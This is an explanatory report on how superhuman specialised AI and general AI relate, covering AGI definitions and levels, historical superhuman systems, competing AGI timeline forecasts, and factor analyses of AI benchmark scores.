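# Superhuman specialised AI and general AI: how they coexist, combine and compete

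## What do narrow, general and superhuman mean, and what is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many tasks they can do and how well they do each one. A chess program plays better than any human but can do nothing else. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes letters, fixes code, translates and explains tax rules, some of it very well and some of it badly. Researchers call the chess program narrow, or specialised. They call a system general when people can use it for most kinds of mental work, including work that nobody built it for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a general system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary a good deal.

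For most of AI's history, machines have overtaken people one task at a time. Some forecasters expect this to continue, so that AGI will arrive in a world already full of superhuman specialists. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a strong version of this argument. It says that powerful general agents would probably emerge only after many separate AI services had already given the world superintelligent-level capabilities. If this is right, the arrival of AGI might be much less dramatic than many people fear or hope. But the idea contains several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

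### Breadth and depth

Much of the later work on definitions starts from a grid that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known by its subtitle "Levels of AGI", drew up to separate two things that the word "intelligence" runs together. Performance is depth: how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality is breadth: the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. With the examples that they chose in 2023, the grid looks like this:

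| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | none yet |
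| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

In the narrow column, the chess engine Deep Blue, an IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is at Level 4. Stockfish, a chess engine that anyone can download, is at Level 5. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is also at Level 5 because it does that one job better than the world's top scientists. Morris and colleagues call their placings approximate.

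The percentiles above Level 1 refer to adults who already have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, instead proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. An average chess engine or translator would rank much higher against that sample.

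A current general-purpose model is harder to place. In the general column, the rating is the minimum level a system reaches across most cognitive tasks, so a few outstanding skills do not raise it. In 2023 the best chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gave the models of early 2026 the same rating. He thought they were superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks of several hours, but worse than almost anyone at managing a job lasting more than a couple of days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose systems, describes the same unevenness when it calls their capabilities "jagged".

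In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, its president, said that for him personally AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) set out to supply them. Google DeepMind's researchers are more reserved. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI to mean the grid's "Competent AGI" and describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

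So a model like Astra belongs in the general column, though people disagree about whether it is Emerging or Competent, and it performs at the Superhuman level on many single tasks. The grid isn't specific enough to resolve this disagreement, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They guessed that the share would be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, notes that the link between percentiles and levels also needs more detail. Some of the disagreement over whether AGI is here comes from these gaps in the grid.

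### How high is the bar?

"Superhuman" is the clearest of the three words. It means better than the best people at a given task. Whether a system meets that standard can depend on what tools those people have, since a mathematician with a computer is harder to beat than one with a pencil. Morris and colleagues let the designers of each test decide which tools the humans may use.

By the grid's definition, a superhuman general system, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), has to outperform every individual human. Genewein and colleagues require ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

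AGI has no agreed threshold. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it across ten cognitive domains. Todd reports that GPT-5 scored 57% on that test, near the human level on knowledge and writing but far below it on memory. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, which no human has ever done.

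These differences matter for any claim about what comes before AGI. The higher the bar for AGI, the more time specialised systems have to become superhuman first. A system at the median human level across most tasks may well be superhuman at many of them, as Genewein and colleagues expect of the first AGI. A superhuman skill may therefore belong to a general system rather than a specialised one.

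Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. They stress that a capable system need not be autonomous, so people can build an AGI and still limit what it does on its own.

### The awkward middle

A large group of systems falls between the chess engine and the general system and fits neither column well. These multi-task narrow AI systems perform many tasks, perhaps very many, but cannot take on most new ones without further development. The grid defines "narrow" as a clearly scoped task "or set of tasks", with no limit on the size of the set. It lists the large language models of 2023 twice, as Emerging AGI and, for essays and simple code, as Competent Narrow AI.

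Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), replaced the two columns with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as a yes-or-no property. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a single "broad" column for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains.

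Both repairs help with description, but counting skills more finely does not solve the main problem, which is that a system's current skills don't show how well it can learn new ones. Suppose one office system does a thousand clerical tasks at expert level but stays exactly as its developers shipped it, while a rival does only a hundred but can learn another from a few days of examples. The first system is broader on the day of purchase, but it may be less useful than the second after the tax forms change and the company moves into a new line of business. Morris and colleagues include the ability to learn new skills in their definition of "general" largely because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use.

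### Doing and learning

Drexler took the distinction between learning and competence further than most. He observed that we call a child intelligent because she learns fast, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. The two are so closely linked in people that we use one word for both. But if a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, she would still give brilliant answers, and we would still call her intelligent. Yet the standard definitions of superintelligence, from the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, mention only competence.

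AI developers routinely make this separation. They run a learning algorithm to produce a trained system, which need not contain the algorithm. In reinforcement learning, for instance, rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, and the finished system then works without them. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software. Developers can also pool the experience of thousands of running copies and use it to train and release an upgrade, which is a kind of learning that no individual copy does.

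Today's general-purpose models fall between the frozen expert and the child. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or "in context", meaning from the material available to them during a session. The researchers think robust behaviour requires a system to retain what it learns over time. Tom's Guide reports that in April 2026 Hassabis named continuous learning as one of the unsolved problems.

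Definitions of AGI divide along the same line. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort them by whether the system must do tasks out of the box or learn to do them, and by whether the tasks are anything at all, anything humans can do, or only the important part of either. They prefer definitions based on learning, partly because learning has a natural measure, the speed of adaptation to a new task, while a test of doing needs an ever-growing list of tasks. They also dispute that people are general.

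There is one fully mathematical definition, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007 and which Genewein and colleagues use as a guide. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so that simple environments count for more. A chess engine can excel in only a sliver of these environments. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so a high score depends on finding out, and the agent with the highest possible score is accordingly a learning algorithm. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure together, and not with the trained model. Nobody can compute the score exactly. Its use is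 to show that generality can be a matter of degree, with no natural point at which "narrow" ends.

### One system or many

A narrow, general or superhuman system can be either unitary or composite. A unitary system has all the relevant abilities in one model or agent. A composite system combines the abilities of several models or agents, by routing each request to a suitable component, by delegation or by trade. Often one component, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, assigns them and assembles the results. A hospital might have one system that reads scans, another that checks drug interactions and an orchestrator that sends each case to the right one.

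"General" can describe a single system or a group of systems or people working together. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, and the first entry in the general column of their grid is a composite, Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers pay human workers to do small tasks. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. Drexler treats general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which a pool of services could supply even if no single agent had it.

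Testing practice is moving the same way. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, because the bare model is hard to isolate and testing it reveals little about the product people use. They acknowledge that this makes the intelligence attributed to a model depend on its harness, the software that surrounds it. For example, AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a system must explore without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests.

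### Four claims

With these words in hand, the idea that AGI will arrive among superhuman specialists comes apart into four claims:

- Specialists come first: people will have superhuman systems for many important tasks before they have a general one.
- A general system can be made of specialists.
- Specialists change the demand for a general system, and with it the date at which one arrives.
- A general system that arrives among capable specialists gains less power than it would have gained without them.

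The claims concern order, composition, demand and power, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The claim about order is about dates and depends on the definition of AGI. Composition is an engineering question. In the weak reading, the assembled system may cover a long list of existing tasks, and in the strong reading it may also be able to take up new ones.

The claim about demand concerns whether specialised and general AI are economic substitutes or complements. Two goods are substitutes if a lower price for one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. Specialised systems may therefore take funding away from general AI if they are substitutes for it, or lead to it being built sooner if they are complements.

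Power has to be judged across the whole world, not one machine at a time. In the extreme case, one actor has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The result would be a unipolar world, where one actor or system holds far more power than all the others combined. In a multipolar world, several hold comparable power.

Any of the four claims can be true while another is false. If engineers built a general system out of specialists they trained only after a unitary AGI existed, the claim about composition would be true and the claim about order would be false. Specialists might also arrive decades before a general system without changing the demand for one.

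The claim that superhuman specialists will arrive before AGI is easily confused with a claim about which will have more power. Suppose two business partners agree that the best chip designer, the best drug-discovery system and the best finder of software flaws will all be specialised AIs by the time AGI appears. One expects AGI to gain more power in a world with these specialists than in one without them, because it could rent them like any other customer and coordinate them faster than a human firm could. The other expects the specialists' owners to use them to protect their own position, leaving little power for AGI to gain. The partners disagree about who will control the specialists and on what terms a general system could use them, and the order of arrival settles neither question.

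## Have superhuman specialists come first, and must they?

Machines overtook the best people at a handful of tasks long before anyone had a plausible candidate for AGI. Five well-known cases:

| Task | System and date | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue, May 1997 | beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ |
| Othello | Logistello, August 1997 | beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 |
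| Go | AlphaGo, March 2016 | beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 |
| Two-player no-limit poker | Libratus, January 2017 | beat four professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, over 120,000 hands |
| Protein structure prediction | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | median error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next-best entrant |

Deep Blue beat Kasparov only narrowly in 1997, after losing to him 4–2 the year before, and six games cannot show that a machine is better than every human. A program on an ordinary PC did not beat a reigning champion in a match until 2006, when Deep Fritz defeated Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. Go programs went from first beating a top player to being clearly better than all humans in about a year.

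The AlphaFold figures come from CASP, a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. No person can predict a protein's structure by eye, so AlphaFold competed against other programs. Human performance has to be compared through laboratory work, which can take months or years for one structure. DeepMind published the method in July 2021.

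Some superhuman specialists did come before general AI. Whether we can infer much from this about the rest of human work depends on why AI mastered their tasks early.

### Why these tasks?

In all five cases, a computer can score an attempt exactly and with little computation. A game ends in a win or a loss, a poker hand ends in a sum of money won or lost, and the error in a predicted protein structure is measured as a distance.

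The developers also had a huge number of attempts or examples to score. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules, played nearly five million games against itself in three days, and then beat the version that had defeated Lee 100 games to none. Protein folding takes far more computation to simulate than a game of Go, but AlphaFold's developers had a public archive of some 170,000 structures that biologists had built up over half a century.

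Most paid work doesn't provide quick feedback or allow many repeated attempts. For example, a manager may learn only years later whether a reorganisation worked, and she can't run it a million times to find out.

The early wins were also at things that people find hard. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but could not match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and we do it rather badly.

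The paradox has held up better for movement than for sight. In 2015 an image classifier trained on more than a million labelled pictures made fewer errors than a human annotator on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. Sight is far older than chess, so evolutionary age can't be the whole explanation. The amount of training data seems to matter at least as much, and there is no dataset of similar size for what a plumber's hands feel.

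In 2019, the importance of data looked like a good reason to expect a long period dominated by specialised AI. AI researcher Richard Ngo's blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019) disputed much of Drexler's picture but was sympathetic to this part of it. Ngo suggested that deep learning systems might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without ever learning to reason in general ways. If the same happened across most professions, AI services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed.

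### How much is true by definition?

Part of the claim needs no history at all. Suppose that AGI means one system that passes every task on a list, and let T₁, …, Tₙ be the dates on which any system first passes each task. Then

T(AGI) ≥ max(T₁, …, Tₙ)

because a system that must pass every task cannot arrive before the last task falls.

This result does not show that superhuman specialists must come first. All the dates could be equal, in which case nothing comes first. The systems that pass the early tasks need not be specialists. The inequality also holds only when the standard for each task is the same on both sides. If AGI needs only the skill of a median adult, it could in principle arrive before any machine was superhuman at anything.

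The gap between the first and last dates depends on how closely the dates are linked. If ten tasks each fall at an independent, random moment in the next 20 years, the first falls after about 1.8 years on average and the last after about 18.2. This is because ten random points divide the 20 years into eleven stretches with the same average length, 20/11 or about 1.8 years.

Now suppose that half the spread in dates is common to all ten tasks. They all depend on the same advance, perhaps cheaper chips or a better training method, which arrives at a random time in the first 10 years. Each task then has its own random delay of up to 10 years. The shared delay moves every date by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap between the first and last, which now averages 10 × 9/11, or 8.2 years. If the whole spread is shared, all ten dates are the same.

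| How the dates are linked | Expected first date | Expected last date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.8 years | 18.2 years | 16.4 years |
| Half the spread in common | 5.9 years | 14.1 years | 8.2 years |
| Entirely in common | 10 years | 10 years | 0 |

A longer list of tasks makes surprisingly little difference. The gap is 16.4 years with ten independent tasks and 19.6 with a hundred. It depends far more on how closely the dates for different tasks are linked. The size of the gap therefore can't be deduced by logic alone, because how far AI abilities rise together is an empirical question.

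### When the generalist gets there first

Since about 2020, many skills have appeared together in single AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, was trained only to predict the next word of a text, but it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Later models improved at most of these tasks at once.

Ngo had already given a reason to expect this. People reuse the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many AI services need similar faculties, it is more efficient to put them into one system. This seems to have happened with his own example, lawyers. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the head of applied research at Harvey, a company that develops AI for legal services, compared GPT-6 Astra's approach to that of a discerning lawyer. The comparison comes from OpenAI's launch announcement,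 so it is weak evidence of the model's quality, but Harvey was testing a general model rather than one trained on court documents to imitate lawyers.

Computer security has some of the clearest cases outside mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each was the kind of flaw that lets an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers. They also mention the port of Bun, a programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Nobody has compared a human team with AI on either job, so "superhuman" is an inference from scale and speed. Such work still takes a great deal of computing power.

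A case from late 2026 is more striking but harder to judge. According to the Associated Press, in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Anthropic said that unreleased versions of Claude, its general-purpose model, had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems that encryption relies on. Quantum computers could use the method even against newer encryption meant to resist them, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Anthropic said that nobody could currently use the findings for a practical attack, and three US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. If the discovery holds up, a general model will have found something that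 human cryptographers had missed, though that would not make it better than all of them at cryptography.

Specialists still lead in some areas, such as forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans at traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Most of these forecasters are specialised systems from start-ups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. The specialised systems are built by adding a forecasting harness to an AI, so much of their skill probably comes from general models. If so, the usual order has partly reversed, because the general model came first, a firm turned it into a specialist, and the next general model is about to catch up.

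Clear scoring still affects which skills come early, even inside a general model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* covers software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at such tasks even when they would take a person years or decades, but nine times out of ten only when they would take roughly hours or days. Skills can therefore still arrive years apart within one line of general models, as in the worked example, and separate specialists would not necessarily fill the gap.

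### Forecasts that assume an order

CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, treats narrow and general AI as alternatives. The world gets narrower systems for particular applications if progress levels off, and autonomous general-purpose agents if AI speeds up its own research. In these scenarios, narrow AI is more what we are left with if general AI fails to arrive than a stage on the way to it.

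The best-known staged forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Scott Alexander, who helped to write it, sets out the order in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now tracks several milestones along this path:

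- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecast dates have shifted a lot. In January 2026 the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive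 in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, was more cautious, giving the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. A system that can replace researchers can presumably also replace programmers, so their first forecast implies an Automated Coder by the end of 2027.

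The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. They deserve credit for reporting this, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the new dates.

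The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasters rely on tidy benchmark tasks. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than AI 2027 had projected.

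If the AI Futures Project is right, superhuman specialists would not have come first in the way that Deep Blue did. The definition of the Automated Coder does not require a system that can only code, and the group extrapolates from general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The stages are also close together, and each helps to cause the next, because AI that is good at coding speeds up the research that produces other capabilities. Even so, the forecasters are unsure how long the coder would stay ahead. When Halstead adjusted the model's estimates, he randomly capped the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped.

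*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives dates that would allow a much longer gap. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, gave a median of 2047. Combining the experts' medians gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

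These dates are decades later than the AI Futures Project's, and the two groups disagree about how quickly AI will master the last tasks once it has mastered the first. The definition of AGI used here can't explain the gap. It is demanding, because one occupation that AI can't yet do is enough to delay AGI, but the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is harder still to achieve, because it has to beat the top experts and not just the 90th percentile.

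The panel's forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

If Moravec's paradox still applies, physical work would widen the gap further. The site Metaculus hosts forecasts for two versions of AGI. The "weakly general" version has to pass a text-based Turing test and a school mathematics exam, and do well on a set of language puzzles and an old video game. The full version has to, among other things, assemble a model car. Metaculus forecasters have predicted that the full version will arrive several years after the weak one.

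### Has AGI already arrived?

All of these forecasts assume that AGI is still to come. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that it is already here. They say general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, doubts that the term "AGI" is still very useful. HotNews.ro reports that he thinks it made sense when AI could only play chess and Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general.

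The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, is more cautious. GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of the test's levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, according to Live Science. The foundation's president called this a meaningful step change. But the organisers said that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Zvi's impression in *AI #197* was that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

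Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further than Chen and says that superintelligence is arriving. He cites a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which AI helped to produce in November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Wang argues that AI has now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, and that a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds it back elsewhere.

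The AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made a similar inference in 1958, when they wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue turned out to be good only at chess. Wang has a better case than they did, because the systems he discusses can also do many other things. Still, as Moravec more or less pointed out, the hardest task for people need not be the last one machines learn to do.

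If Chen and his colleagues are right, AGI arrived when there were superhuman specialists for board games, poker, protein structures and a modest number of other tasks, but not across law, medicine, management and most of science. Some specialists would then have come first, but Drexler's much stronger prediction, that superintelligent-level services would come before general agents, would already have failed.

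If AGI is still to come, that prediction is still open and may remain so for decades, going by the Forecasting Research Institute's dates. More superhuman abilities would then certainly come before AGI. But if general models keep acquiring these abilities as they have since 2020, many will belong to a few systems that are not quite general. Drexler's world of separate services would then come about only if somebody built specialists worth having alongside those systems.

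## Do AI abilities rise together or separately?

Whether specialised models are worth building alongside general ones depends partly on how closely AI abilities are linked. If whatever makes a model better at mathematics also makes it better at law, a company that sells a legal model has to compete with general models that improve at law as a by-product. A company that works only on law has a better chance of staying ahead if law needs its own data and research. How closely abilities are linked also determines how much time passes between the first and last abilities to arrive, as in the example of the ten tasks.

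Researchers look for links between AI abilities by applying methods from psychology to scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026).

### A toy example

Suppose that three models take three tests:

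| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Maths and coding abilities rise together, so their correlation is 1. Legal ability varies partly independently and has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other two.

Principal component analysis first puts the tests on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here a score of 40 becomes −1, 50 becomes 0 and 60 becomes 1. The method then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models. The weights are 0.63 for maths, 0.63 for coding and 0.46 for law, which gives A a total of −1.26, B −0.46 and C 1.72. The variance of these totals is 2.37. Each of the three rescaled tests has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3, and this first component accounts for 2.37/3, or 79%, of it. A second component, roughly the difference between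 law and the other two tests, accounts for the remaining 21%.

If the first component is large and gives every test a positive weight, researchers call it a general factor. In people, it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores, according to Krakauer.

Factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis, treats each score as the result of hidden abilities that several tests share, plus a part specific to that test. It tries to explain only the shared part, so the percentages of variation explained by the two methods are not strictly comparable. To decide whether a second component is more than noise, researchers often use parallel analysis. They generate many sets of random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in at least 95% of the random sets.

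### One large factor

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in maths almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are uncertain.

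Other researchers have measured the general factor directly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* mainly examines what remains after removing it. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, measured it as background for their own psychological tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. *AGC-Bench* (2026) is about creativity.

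| Study | Sample | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | benchmarks from 2023 on, models with at least eight scores | principal components | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | principal components | 79.4% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, 6 creative domains | one-factor extraction | 81.5% |
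| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | principal components | 90% |

These results are not fully independent, because Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both took their scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Zhu began with 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting, so the same model can count more than once. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Epoch AI's share may be lower because its benchmarks are more varied, including tests of video understanding and computer use, and because it had to estimate many missing scores.

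A single number also predicts scores quite well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and predicted

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number really captures a model's abilities. They chose it because it was the simplest thing to try.

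### Claudiness

Models score high on the second component in Epoch AI's analysis if they are good at office work and computer use but relatively bad at vision and the hardest maths. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, with GPT-5 at the other end. The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis.

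Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a multimodal one. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Anthropic has worked heavily on coding agents, so this looks like mild specialisation among general-purpose models.

Zhu tested whether the information that an average score misses is useful for prediction. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of paid work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain became a loss when he used methods based on decision trees, though those fitted the data worse overall.

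Haznitrama and colleagues found a stronger hint of a separate ability. They gave models Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles. The first comparison included at most ten models and the second six, so adding a few more could change either figure a lot.

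Researchers do not agree on how many factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to one factor but finds that up to three components pass parallel analysis. Zhu reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models in 2023, and that Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60 models in 2026. He thinks the number depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data.

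### Did reasoning models break up the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since 2024, as developers turned to models that use tools and reason at length before answering. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but 58% of the possible scores are missing.

Krakauer's most dramatic figure is a fall in the first component from 92% to 64% on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and coding. The 92% comes from eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and the 64% from only four released since September 2024. He acknowledges that four models on four tests are too few to confirm a second factor. The earlier "rise" in his title has even less support, because the 79% before the peak comes from three models.

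He has a firmer comparison on five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77% with seven models in each group. But the second group covers April to September 2024, before the first reasoning models, so they can't have caused that fall. The evidence that they caused a further fall comes from the group of four.

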